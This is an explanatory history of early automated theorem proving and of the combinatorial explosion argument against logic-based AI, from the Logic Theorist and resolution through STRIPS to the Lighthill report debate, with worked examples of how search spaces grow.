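# The combinatorial explosion as an argument against formal logic in artificial intelligence

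## What is the combinatorial explosion, and why does it affect logic?

The combinatorial explosion is the growth, often exponential, in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger, until even faster computers help little. A traveller can visit 5 cities in 120 different orders, and 15 cities in more than a trillion. In the early 1970s, critics of artificial intelligence used this growth as an argument against building intelligent programs by writing down what a program should know as sentences of formal logic and letting it deduce the rest.

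### Axioms, deduction and the advice taker

The usual language for such programs is first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, which can express "for all" and "there exists" exactly. An axiom is a sentence in a formal language that a program takes as given. Deduction derives new sentences from axioms by rules that preserve truth, so if the axioms are true, everything deduced from them is also true, however long the chain of deductions. For example, from "every train to Leeds stops at York" and "the 9:15 is a train to Leeds", a program can deduce that the 9:15 stops at York.

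Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described the Logic Theorist, an early program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. They defined a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, is a theorem already proved, or follows from earlier statements by the rules of logic. A machine can therefore check a proof easily. According to *Formal reasoning* (1975), a note in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, first-order logic defines consequence so precisely that a program can tell whether a statement follows directly from one or two others, and can check a long chain of reasoning step by step.

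Finding the chain is much harder. Newell and colleagues pointed out that the rules of logic are like the rules of chess. They define which steps are legal but give no guidance on which legal step leads to the theorem. A program without such guidance has to try different steps, and all the steps or sequences of steps it might have to try make up its search space. Teaching notes from the University of Cambridge contrast this with a person, who picks the right sentences to combine partly by intuition. The machine has to search instead, and its search may explode or never end.

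McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed the "advice taker", an early plan for an intelligent program based entirely on deduction. He had presented it at a conference in England in late 1958. A user would tell the program facts as sentences, and the program would deduce their consequences and carry out any that had the form of a command. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Its sixteen premises cover locations (the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the same county), where one can walk and where one can drive, and the man's wish to be at the airport. After deducing eight sentences, the program has the command to walk from the desk to the car.

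The scheme was attractive because the program's behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", and the person making them would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked inside. *Formal reasoning* describes the wider hope of the time that a program would solve a problem by proving that a solution exists, and that the proof would produce the solution as a by-product.

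In the discussion after the talk, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to McCarthy's axiom that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. He said that "at" seemed to mean something like "right next to", and that on this reading the axiom is false, since a chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. Valid deduction from a false axiom can lead to false conclusions. The combinatorial explosion is a separate difficulty that arises even when every axiom is true.

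### Two sums

Suppose a program has *b* choices at each step and a solution takes *n* steps. There are *b* sequences of one step, *b* × *b* sequences of two steps, and *bⁿ* sequences of *n* steps. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, and a computer that tests a million sequences a second can test them all in under three hours. For sequences of twenty steps, the same computer would need more than three million years. A computer ten times as fast could search only one more step in the same time.

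The possibilities form a tree with *b* branches at every branching point, and the trees for real problems can have far more branches at each point than this one. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the standard figures for chess of about 35 legal moves at each turn and about 80 turns in a game, which make roughly 10¹²³ possible games. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used the same formula in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) and concluded that even the biggest and fastest computers are no substitute for knowing which branches to grow.

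A program can shrink the search by considering fewer choices at each step. If it can discard eight of its ten choices each time, the ten billion sequences fall to 1,024. In the best case, only one choice remains at each step and no search is needed. Newell and Simon gave the example of solving AX + B = CX + D, where anyone who compares the equation with the desired form, X = something, can see at each point what to subtract or divide by. Such cases are rare. In most problems, a more selective program only delays the explosion. With two choices per step, the number of sequences passes ten billion at step 34.

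The second calculation concerns the number of sentences a program stores. Many theorem-proving programs use a rule that combines two sentences into a new one; the best known is resolution, published in 1965. A program with *m* sentences has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs to try. Suppose, as a worst case, that every pair yields a new sentence, and that the program adds all of these to its store and starts again.

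| Sentences at the start | Pairs to try | Sentences after one round | Pairs to try in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 1,485 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | about 12.7 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500,500 | about 125 billion |

After one more round, the program that started with 1,000 sentences would face a number of pairs with 22 digits.

No real program fares quite this badly, because most pairs of sentences yield nothing when combined. The sentence about trains to Leeds, for example, yields nothing with one about the boiling point of water. But even a few sentences can keep the process going. *SAT Solving for Variants of First-Order Subsumption* (2024) notes that first-order formulas in general have infinitely many consequences, and gives an example about reversing a list. Once a program holds that a list of positive numbers stays positive when reversed, it can deduce that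 the list stays positive when reversed twice, three times, and so on for ever. All of these deductions are true, but hardly any will ever be useful.

Modern provers therefore spend much of their effort deleting sentences. They keep their sentences as clauses, statements that at least one of several simple conditions holds. *Coming to Terms with Quantified Reasoning* (2016) explains that a straightforward version of the procedure would be inefficient because the set of clauses grows at every step. Provers therefore delete clauses that other clauses make redundant. This helps a good deal, but a clause can be useless for the question at hand without being redundant. *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of the work of a pioneer of automated proof, describes the mass of useless clauses as still the main drawback of methods based on resolution.

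The second sum is more worrying for a program that is meant to hold a lot of knowledge. In the first, the tree grows because the solution is longer, and people expect hard questions to take longer. In the second, the number of pairs grows because the program has more sentences in its store. McCarthy's sixteen premises about the airport make 120 pairs. In a store of 1,000 sentences, the rest of them about unrelated subjects such as cooking and taxes, there are 499,500 pairs, although the question is no harder and the answer still takes the same eight sentences. A program with common sense would need far more than 1,000 sentences. Adding sentences is the obvious way to fill gaps in a program's knowledge, but it also makes the program slower at what it could already do.

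In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill (1972) used "combinatorial explosion" to mean the growth in the number of ways to group the items of a knowledge base as the base gets larger. McCarthy had seen the danger from the start, and he warned in his paper that the advice taker should never apply its deduction routine to all the information it has at once, because that would take too long.

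A sentence about the kings of France does little harm to reasoning about a car, because it will not combine with sentences about cars. The damage comes from general axioms, which apply to almost anything. *Layered Clause Selection for Theory Reasoning* (2020) reports that people now routinely add axioms of arithmetic to a problem so that a prover can reason about numbers. These axioms combine with one another and with much else, producing a huge number of extra consequences. The prover's usual method for choosing what to work on next often puts those consequences first, so the prover spends its time where it has little chance of finding a proof. A large store of common sense would be full of general axioms about time, place, cause and quantity.

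More knowledge can also make a proof easier, and experiments with the Logic Theorist showed both effects. With all the earlier theorems of its textbook in memory, the program took about 45 minutes to prove one theorem, because it tried so many approaches that led nowhere. When Newell and colleagues gave it only the axioms and a single well-chosen theorem, it took about 15 minutes. The program proved a different theorem in about ten seconds with all the earlier results available, but failed to prove it from the axioms alone.

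The first sum accounts for both outcomes. A lemma is an intermediate result that a program proves once and stores for reuse. It can shorten the solution, which reduces *n*, but it also adds one more thing to try at every step, which raises *b*. Results for two theorems on one 1950s machine are not enough to show which effect is stronger in general, but they suggest that it matters a great deal whether the stored sentences are the right ones for the question.

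### Heuristics

A program therefore needs a way to tell the promising steps from the rest. A heuristic is a rule that narrows a search by a good guess, usually without a guarantee that it will work. Someone who has lost their keys could search the house inch by inch and be certain to find them if they are there. Almost everyone instead looks first in the places they have been in the last hour, which is usually quicker but sometimes fails.

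Provers use guesses of this kind all the time. According to *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (2026), most leading provers pick one unprocessed clause at a time and combine it with the clauses they have already processed. The order in which they pick clauses is generally considered the most important choice in the procedure. They typically prioritize short clauses and clauses that have gone unprocessed for a long time.

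A preference for short clauses applies equally to clauses about geometry and clauses about tax law. The rule about the last hour is also general, since it would help someone find a lost umbrella too. Knowing that this particular family's keys usually turn up in the pocket of yesterday's coat is, by contrast, heuristic knowledge, which is stored know-how about a particular subject that a program can use to choose which steps to try. Lighthill had this narrower meaning in mind when he explained the word "heuristic" to his readers. He meant a large stock of knowledge that people had gained by solving problems of the type in question. The difference matters for the argument because a critic who holds that only heuristic methods work may mean either that a program must guess or that people must first supply it with what they know about the subject.

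McCarthy separated deduction from know-how in his proposed program, the advice taker. The routine that drew conclusions would ignore the subject matter. Any intelligence the program had would lie in the procedures that chose which premises to give that routine, and the heuristics behind the choice would be sentences that a user could add or change. For example, facts about getting from place to place might be filed under the goal of being somewhere, so that a program with that goal would find them first. But nobody had written the program yet, and McCarthy said he had no complete answer to how it would collect the sixteen premises from everything in its memory, or how the deduction would then proceed.

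Fourteen years later, the critics of logic raised both points again. They argued that deduction does not scale, because the search becomes too large for any computer as the problem or the body of knowledge grows. They also argued that a list of axioms is an awkward way to store knowledge, because a program cannot easily find the facts it needs or tell how to use them. The rest of this report examines how far each complaint is right.

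## What happened when early programs tried to solve problems by proving theorems?

Between 1956 and 1971, several research groups in the United States built programs that solved problems by proving theorems. The earliest proved results from a logic book, and by 1971 one was using proofs to help plan a robot's movements. At almost every stage, the search became too large for the computer, but for different reasons.

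### The Logic Theorist and Hao Wang's reply

Newell, Shaw and Simon tested the Logic Theorist on the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. These theorems belong to propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "if". The program looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would match its target after a substitution. If it found none, it broke the problem into smaller ones. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the RAND Corporation report on the design, likens these methods to those that psychologists had observed in people.

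The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems. Most of the failures came when it ran out of time or memory, though its designers knew of one theorem that it could never prove. They compared the program with the "British Museum algorithm", which generates every possible proof until it finds the right one. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, which says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Its designers estimated that automatic procedures like the British Museum algorithm would need thousands of years to prove the same theorem.

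The logician Hao Wang replied in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that they had chosen a particularly inefficient algorithm for comparison. In the summer of 1958 he had written a program for the IBM 704 computer that used a decision procedure, a method that always ends with either a proof or a disproof. The program writes its assumptions to the left of an arrow and what it must show to the right, then removes one logical word at a time. For theorem 2.45, it starts with "not (P or Q)" on the left and "not P" on the right. Removing the "not" from a statement moves it to the other side, so P moves to the left and "P or Q" moves to the right, where it becomes a list of two alternatives, P and Q. P is now on both sides, which proves the theorem.

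Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, spending less than half a minute on calculation and the rest on reading cards and printing. It took three seconds to prove theorem 2.45 and six to prove theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had failed to prove after 23 minutes. The two programs ran on different computers, so their times are only roughly comparable, but Wang's method was also certain to settle every statement of this kind, given enough time.

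Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, thinks that Newell and his colleagues largely talked past Wang, and he past them, because they wanted to understand human thought and he wanted an efficient prover. But Davis also thinks Newell's group invited Wang's criticism by giving the impression that the British Museum algorithm was the only alternative to heuristics. So the experiment showed that the Logic Theorist beat blind enumeration, but not that a program needs human-like heuristics to prove theorems in propositional logic.

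Wang's method also produced a combinatorial explosion. Removing an "if and only if" splits a line of the proof into two, and one test theorem contained 13 of them. Its proof had 16,383 lines and took the machine nearly half an hour, even without printing. With ten more uses of "if and only if", it would have taken about three weeks.

Wang also had a program form its own statements and keep the nontrivial theorems. About one in 14 of its half a million candidates would have qualified. After a few hours the printout was so long that he did not try to analyse it.

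### Listing the instances

First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists" to propositional logic, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is provable. A program can still search for a proof, but if there is none, the search may never end.

Another of Wang's programs proved 139 of the 158 theorems in the next five chapters of *Principia*. Wang pointed out that all 158 belong to a class of statements for which a decision procedure exists. Even on these, the program sometimes printed most of a proof quickly and then paused for more than two minutes because it was trying the possible ways to replace the variables one at a time.

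Provers for full first-order logic faced the same task on a larger scale. A general axiom covers infinitely many cases, but a theorem by the French logician Jacques Herbrand means that a program never has to consider them all. To prove a statement, the program adds the statement's denial to the axioms and looks for a contradiction. An instance of an axiom or of the denial is a copy with particular names in place of the variables. If the axioms and the denial conflict, some finite set of their instances also conflicts. So a program can list instances, test the list with the methods of propositional logic, and extend the list if it finds no contradiction.

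The names, which logicians call terms, come from the problem itself. "Everyone has a mother", for example, becomes a statement about x and mother(x). If the problem also mentions Ada, the terms are Ada, mother(Ada), mother(mother(Ada)) and so on without end. A function that takes two arguments produces terms much faster. With one constant, *a*, and one such function, *f*, one level of nesting gives two terms, *a* and *f*(*a*, *a*). At each further level, any two existing terms can go inside *f*, so the new total is one more than the square of the old one.

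| Levels of nesting | Terms | Instances of a clause with two variables | Instances of a clause with three variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 3 | 26 | 676 | 17,576 |
| 4 | 677 | 458,329 | about 310 million |
| 5 | 458,330 | about 210 billion | about 10¹⁷ |

Paul Gilmore wrote one of the first provers of this kind, also for the IBM 704. Gilmore reported that it could prove moderately complicated sentences in up to two minutes. In 1960 Davis and Putnam, in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, took up a formula on which it had failed. The formula states that there are an x and a y such that, for every z:

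- if F(x, y), then F(y, z) and F(z, z);
- if F(x, y) and G(x, y), then G(x, z) and G(z, z).

This is true whatever relations F and G stand for. Its denial has two variables and one two-place function, so its terms grow exactly as in the table. In the order that Davis and Putnam used, the contradiction appears at the 25th instance, when the list has covered every pair of the first five terms. Gilmore's program got through seven instances in 21 minutes without producing a result. Davis and Putnam found the proof by hand in less than half an hour.

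Twenty-five instances is a short list, but Gilmore's program tested it inefficiently, by multiplying it out as (p + q)(r + s) multiplies out to four products. Each instance of this formula has three clauses, with one, three and four conditions, which makes 12 combinations. Seven instances make about 36 million combinations before any cancel, and 25 make a 27-digit number of them.

Davis and Putnam simplified the clauses directly. If a clause has only one condition, that condition must hold. The program can then delete every other clause that contains it and cross out its opposite in the rest. This often leaves another clause with a single condition, and the process repeats. On the test formula, this rule alone was enough to reach the contradiction. For harder cases, they had another rule that eliminates one condition at a time, and they calculated that the number of steps would grow only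 in proportion to the number of different conditions.

When Davis, Logemann and Loveland programmed the method, they found that the elimination rule quickly made the clauses longer and more numerous. As they reported in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (1962), they replaced the rule with one that tries a condition first as true and then as false. The new program proved the test formula in under two minutes and could handle one or two thousand instances, up from a previous limit of ten or twenty.

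Davis and his colleagues had hoped that their program would also prove an elementary theorem about groups, the algebraic structures in which every element has an inverse. The theorem is that an inverse that works on the left also works on the right. A person can prove it in eight short steps, and seven clauses are enough to produce the contradiction once the right terms are substituted for the variables. But the problem has six variables, and the program tried combinations of terms in a fixed order. It would have had to generate at least 3,003 instances to reach the last one it needed, and its memory filled up at about 1,300.

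The number of instances needed to prove one theorem also ranged from 500 to 5,000, depending on the order of the punched cards. A larger memory would have allowed perhaps four times as many instances, just enough for the group theorem. But Davis and colleagues thought this hardly worth pursuing, because putting the conclusion before the axioms could again make the proof need more instances than the memory could hold. They concluded that progress would have to come from leaving out irrelevant instances. Davis later called it rather naive to have thought that testing the list was the main obstacle.

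### Resolution and unification

In 1960, the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz proposed that a program should put off choosing terms until it knows which ones it needs. J. Alan Robinson built this idea into resolution, which he published in 1965. According to *Resolution, Unification, and Subsumption*, a set of slides made in his memory, Robinson's original task at Argonne National Laboratory was to program the Davis–Putnam procedure.

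Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a condition and the other containing its opposite, and joins what remains of them. From "P or Q" and "not P or R" it derives "Q or R". When the clauses contain variables, the program first has to make the two conditions match, using a method called unification. Suppose one clause says that the mother of x is older than x, and another says that y is not older than Ada. The conditions match if x is Ada and y is the mother of Ada. The program finds these replacements by comparing the two conditions, so it never has to generate other terms, such as Ada's grandmother. Unification makes only the replacements that the match requires, so a single step on clauses with variables can replace infinitely many steps on their instances.

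In a small example of a proof, the question is whether the keys are in the house. Clause 5 is the negation of the statement to be proved.

1. The keys are in the coat.
2. The coat is in the hall.
3. The hall is in the house.
4. If x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z.
5. The keys are not in the house.

Five steps lead to a contradiction:

- Clauses 1 and 4 match if x is the keys and y is the coat. The result is clause 6: if the coat is in z, then the keys are in z.
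- Clauses 2 and 6 give clause 7: the keys are in the hall.
- Clauses 7 and 4 give clause 8: if the hall is in z, then the keys are in z.
- Clauses 3 and 8 give clause 9: the keys are in the house.
- Clauses 9 and 5 contradict each other, which completes the proof.

An unguided program would not follow this path directly. If it tries every pair, the first round produces eight new clauses. Six come from matching each of the three facts with each condition of clause 4. The seventh comes from matching the denial with clause 4's conclusion, and the eighth from combining clause 4 with a copy of itself, which gives a rule about four things, each inside the next.

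If we add ten facts about a neighbour's kitchen, such as "the spoon is in the drawer", each also matches clause 4 in two ways, so the first round produces 28 new clauses instead of eight. In the second round, these results combine to give clauses such as "if the coat is in the spoon, then the keys are in the drawer". There is one clause of this form for every ordered pair of facts, including each fact paired with itself, which makes nine with the original three facts and 169 with thirteen. The extra 160 all follow from the facts, but none helps to find the keys.

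Researchers soon looked for ways to restrict the choice of pairs. In the "set of support" strategy, which Larry Wos and his colleagues published in 1965, every step must use the denial or something derived from it. In the example, the denial and clause 4 give "the keys are not in y, or y is not in the house". No kitchen fact matches either part, so the program doesn't use the kitchen facts at first. But applying clause 4 again gives "the keys are not in w, or w is not in y, or y is not in the house". The middle condition matches every stored fact, including the one about the spoon, so the strategy no longer excludes the kitchen facts.

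Davis recalls that, on harder problems, unrestricted resolution could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof. Later work proved that some theorems of propositional logic have only exponentially long resolution proofs, whatever the strategy. Huber (1972) reviewed the field in *The Role of Theorem Proving in Artificial Intelligence* for the US Naval Weapons Laboratory, where he had co-written a prover. He called most of the clauses that resolution generated "irrelevant ballast". He wrote that seven years of refinements had made simple problems solvable, but that more complex ones were still far out of range and further refinements of the same kind were bringing diminishing returns.

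### Questions and plans as theorems

Resolution was general enough that people tried it on problems outside mathematics. Cordell Green's program QA3 stored facts as first-order sentences and answered questions by proving theorems. In *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, Green (1969) extended resolution so that a proof could supply answers other than yes or no. For example, to find out where the keys are, a program can assume that they are not in w, for any w, and keep track of what replaces w as it derives a contradiction. With the clauses above, the answer could be the coat, the hall or the house.

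The same method can produce a plan. The program is asked whether there is a state of the world in which the goal holds, and its answer describes how to reach that state. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, used QA3 to solve two well-known puzzles. In one, a monkey has to work out how to reach some hanging bananas. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs. QA3 also wrote simple computer programs and solved practical problems for a simple robot. Green worked at the Stanford Research Institute, and Green, Yates and colleagues (1969), in *Research in Advanced Formal Theorem-Proving Techniques*, reported that the institute's work on problem solving for its mobile robot had so far relied largely on theorem proving.

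*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) uses a world of toy blocks to show how planning by theorem proving can fail. Block B sits on block A, blocks C and D are clear (they have nothing on them), and the goal is to have A on C and D on A. The solution is to take B off A, put A on C and then put D on A. Each fact must include the state in which it holds, so "C is clear" becomes "C is clear in state 1". Using an axiom about unstacking, the program can prove that A is clear in state 2, after B has been removed. Before it can put A on C, it must also prove that C is clear in state 2. It cannot do so, because no axiom states that C stays clear when B is moved.

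McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had proposed in 1969 to fill such gaps with frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged. With *m* actions and *n* kinds of fact that can change, this takes *m* × *n* axioms. Twenty actions and 500 kinds of fact would need 10,000 axioms, nearly all stating that a particular action does not affect a particular kind of fact.

The proofs also get longer. If a plan has ten actions and the last depends on 50 facts that never change, the program needs 450 deductions to carry those facts through the first nine. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, listed this as a major disadvantage of Green's approach. Another was that the system's efficiency depended heavily on how someone expressed the problem in logic. That weakened one attraction of McCarthy's advice taker, whose users were supposed to need little knowledge of how the program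 worked.

Huber called the theorem prover the weak point of all these applications. He did not think better hardware would help, because even with unlimited memory nobody would know how to organise a prover to draw intelligent conclusions in reasonable time. He suspected the main fault was the attempt to handle everything by one general method, and suggested special methods of inference for particular subjects. Robert Moore later blamed the way these programs controlled deduction, not logic itself.

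In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, also at the Stanford Research Institute, published a planner called STRIPS that used logic for only part of planning. It describes one state of the world at a time as a set of first-order sentences. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand, a list of sentences to delete and a list to add. Taking B off A deletes "B is on A" and adds "A is clear". Every other sentence, including "C is clear", stays in the description, so the program needs neither frame axioms nor deductions to preserve it.

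STRIPS still used a resolution prover, but only to check whether a goal or condition followed from the description of a single state. To choose actions, it used means–ends analysis, a method from an earlier program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. This method looks for actions that reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. When the prover could not show that the goal already held, STRIPS treated the unfinished proof as the difference and looked for an action that would add sentences to the state description to help complete the proof. The conditions required for that action then became a new goal.

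Moving the choice of actions out of the prover made each proof much smaller but lost some of the generality of Green's method. The lists are correct only if an action has the same effects wherever the robot performs it. If taking B off A also made D fall onto C, STRIPS would still treat C as clear unless someone had allowed for that case. STRIPS also still had to search through sequences of actions. Means–ends analysis could narrow that search but could not guarantee that it would stay small.

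## What did Minsky, Papert and Lighthill argue, and how were they answered?

The argument that deduction does not scale came first from inside artificial intelligence. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made it in 1970 and again in 1971. In 1972 James Lighthill made a similar argument in Britain and drew a much harsher conclusion about the field as a whole. Several people answered him, but few defended the theorem provers.

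### Power and knowledge at MIT

In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) asked the US Defense Department's research agency to fund work on knowledge and learning, and explained why they did not want to work on theorem proving. They believed that perceptrons, simple machines that learn by adjusting numerical weights, had diverted much effort in the 1960s. They suspected that theorem proving was becoming another diversion, because researchers were refining a technique and losing sight of its purpose.

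Minsky and Papert's example is a large program that takes in a body of knowledge and tries to prove or disprove statements. The knowledge might be the axioms for groups, or facts about pencils on desks and desks in houses. The program performs acceptably as long as the knowledge is small in amount, narrow in content or carefully worded. As its users relax these restrictions, it "grinds to an exponential stop of one sort or another".

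Minsky and Papert named no program and gave no timings, and in this first version they called the project "hypothetical but typical". But the record of the 1960s supports them. For example, the program by Davis and his colleagues ran out of memory on an elementary theorem about groups.

A year later, Minsky and Papert (1971) repeated the argument in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, an account of their laboratory's work that MIT reissued as a memo in January 1972. They added that provers fail on advanced theorems when they have too little knowledge, because the proof becomes long, and on easy questions when they have too much, because there are too many sentences to combine. So someone has to prepare the prover's data carefully, and that person has already done some of the thinking.

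Minsky and Papert saw two strategies for improving AI programs. The "power" strategy is to look for faster or more parallel computers and better methods of resolution and tree search. Each improvement is meant to be uniform, working the same way whatever the program's knowledge is about. The "knowledge" strategy is to look for better ways to express, recognise and use particular pieces of knowledge. On this view, a scientist who solves a new problem draws on a highly organised stock of facts, models, analogies and planning habits, and apart from that stock, the scientist's thinking might differ little from a child's.

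Minsky and Papert favoured knowledge, but said that nobody held either position in its extreme form and called the contrast a caricature of a trade-off that they did not yet know how to discuss. They thought that intelligent people also have procedures for organising new knowledge and making new procedures and, in particular, that they learn many ways to stop their general methods from producing elaborate but irrelevant deductions.

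They illustrated this kind of knowledge with a mathematician who has to find the volume of an oddly shaped object. In the 1970 version, the mathematician might cut the object into familiar shapes, enclose it tightly in a familiar shape and work out the difference, or transform the space so that the shape becomes familiar. Each of these is advice of the form "if the situation is like A, try method B". The mathematician needs such advice to find the proof, but none of it appears in the finished proof. A program that holds only the axioms of geometry therefore lacks knowledge that mathematicians rely on, even if every theorem of geometry follows from those axioms.

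Another example is an engineer studying how a structure vibrates. The engineer first assumes that every part is perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. The equations then give an absurd answer, infinite resistance at one frequency. The engineer recognises this as the sign of a resonance in the real structure, adds damping to the model, and solves the new equations near that frequency. The improved model may give two resonances close together, which explains what went wrong in the simple one. Almost every statement in the first model is false of the real structure, yet its absurd answer showed the engineer which frequency to examine. A prover that reached an absurdity would have shown only that its assumptions cannot all be true.

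The two documents also estimate how much knowledge a program would need. McCarthy had used sixteen premises for his trip to the airport, but Minsky and Papert wrote that the common sense needed for such a trip would fill a small book. In 1970 they guessed that a powerful intelligence could find its way around the real world with fewer than a million statements. A prover that combined a million statements indiscriminately would have to try about 500 billion pairs in its first round.

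Minsky and Papert also wrote in 1970 that, with enough of the right knowledge, even a trivial deductive system might be good enough. That is hard to reconcile with the combinatorial explosion unless the right knowledge includes advice about which statements to use. By 1971 they said explicitly that nobody could dump common sense into a huge database without organising it. They wanted some pieces of knowledge to direct the use of others.

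Minsky and Papert had little evidence of their own for the knowledge strategy. They could point to successful programs for algebra, chess and chemical analysis, but they described the knowledge in these as logically deep and narrow in subject. Their best example was SHRDLU, a program by their student Terry Winograd that discussed a simulated table of toy blocks in English and moved the blocks on request. They warned that its vocabulary was very small and that it would do less well if the user changed the subject. They had good reason to think that more power alone was not working, but no program had yet shown that organised knowledge would work across a broad range of subjects. Meanwhile, they were not encouraging their students to work on resolution.

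### Criticism from a resolution researcher

The University of Edinburgh was a stronghold of resolution, and Patrick Hayes and Robert Kowalski worked on it there together. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (Hewitt 2009) describes a visit by Papert and his MIT colleague Gerald Sussman, who brought news of SHRDLU and of Micro-Planner, the programming language used for part of it. In Micro-Planner, a programmer can turn "A implies B" into the advice "to show B, try to show A." According to one recollection in Hewitt's history, a visitor was nervous because he had been instructed to tell the assembled experts on resolution that they were completely misguided.

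Hayes came to share some of the visitors' doubts. In 1972 he and Bruce Anderson wrote "The Logician's Folly", which attacked the use of resolution as a uniform proof procedure, a method of deduction that treats all axioms alike, whatever they are about. Hewitt had a stake in this dispute because he had designed Planner, the larger language from which Micro-Planner came. But the paper is good evidence that rivals were not the only critics, since Hayes had worked on resolution himself. Hayes did not conclude that deduction was useless. He thought Micro-Planner was obviously based on deduction, with added control over how the deduction proceeded.

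### The council's commission

Lighthill wrote for the Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities. The council was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted it to buy them an expensive American computer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concern about the cost. Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, best known for his work on fluid flow, and had never worked on AI.

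*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to reconstruct how his report was commissioned. Lighthill worked on it for 39 days and charged £491.40. The council presented the report as an independent view, but Agar shows that it gave him a preliminary steer. He also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. These views help to explain Lighthill's recommendations, but they do not weaken his argument about search.

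Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which included theorem proving. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "building robots", was the general work that was supposed to connect the other two. It included programs with no body, such as those that played chess or planned how to stack imaginary blocks. He thought A and C had achieved something, though less than people had hoped. He found little reason for optimism in B, and he expected the field to split as its useful parts joined the subjects to which they applied.

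The council published the survey in 1973 with four commentaries, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces them. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory largely agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie, both at Edinburgh, wrote the other two commentaries. Michie had founded the AI group there. McCarthy reviewed the volume in 1974.

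### Lighthill's case against general methods

Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. He saw the growing number of ways to group the items of a knowledge base as an obstacle to any large "self-organising" system. He gave no figures, but 100 items can form about 160,000 different groups of three and about 17 trillion groups of ten. With 1,000 items, there are about 166 million groups of three, and the number of groups of ten has 24 digits.

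The argument applied to more than logic. Lighthill used the explosion to explain why programs that learned to recognise spoken words could manage only a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. But theorem proving was one of his main examples. He wrote that results in mathematical logic had made people optimistic in the 1950s and early 1960s. One of these results, the completeness theorem, guarantees that whatever follows from a set of first-order axioms can be proved from them, so a program that went through all possible proofs would eventually find the proof. According to Lighthill, the people most involved now said that these hopes had been disappointed because the explosion rapidly cancelled out any gains in computer power.

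Lighthill was right about blind search, in which even a computer ten times as fast gets little further. But his claim was about faster machines, and researchers had also been improving their methods, above all with resolution. He mentioned resolution only briefly and described it as finding the "greatest common instantiation" of two statements, which is unification, the matching step. The explosion in resolution provers came from the number of new clauses that successful matches produced.

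Lighthill argued that the combinatorial explosion had also made purely logical methods fail at what he called "robot reasoning", or common-sense problem solving. Some researchers had stopped using cameras and mechanical arms and instead gave their programs statements about where the blocks were. He thought many of the resulting programs were ingenious, but that they worked "when and only when" the programmer had put in a substantial amount of human knowledge about the particular problem. General problem-solving programs might interest psychologists, he thought, but their performance on actual problems had always been disappointing.

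Sutherland replied that workers in AI had known about the explosion for years. AI would be a dull subject, he added, if a computer could behave intelligently just by running huge random searches. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, complained that Lighthill treated the problem as a fairly recent discovery, when the field had recognised it from the beginning. McCarthy's own 1958 proposal supports this, since in it he warned against applying deduction to everything a program knows.

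Both men were right about the history, but that does not answer Lighthill's claim, because a field can know about an obstacle for fourteen years without finding a way round it. McCarthy regretted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about how far general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving could take them. He and Lighthill did not disagree about whether unguided deduction could solve hard problems about the world.

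Sutherland also changed the calculation slightly. He wrote that the number of paths through a network grows as *nʳ*, for a path of *r* steps with *n* alternatives at each, which describes growth from longer solutions. Lighthill's definition concerned growth from a larger store of knowledge, even if the solution stays short. Sutherland did say that large knowledge bases make it impossible to search every path, but a defence of AI against Lighthill's version has to explain how a program can avoid searching most of its knowledge.

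### The dispute over the word "heuristic"

The sharpest disagreement was about what followed from the failure of blind search. Lighthill observed that people now widely believed that only heuristic methods worked, meaning methods that rely on people's know-how about the type of problem. He therefore considered the success of these methods "a serious setback to more extreme versions of the AI philosophy". Chess programs, for example, chose moves by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula that people had worked out from their own knowledge of the game. In his view, those people supplied the intelligence and the computer added speed and reliability.

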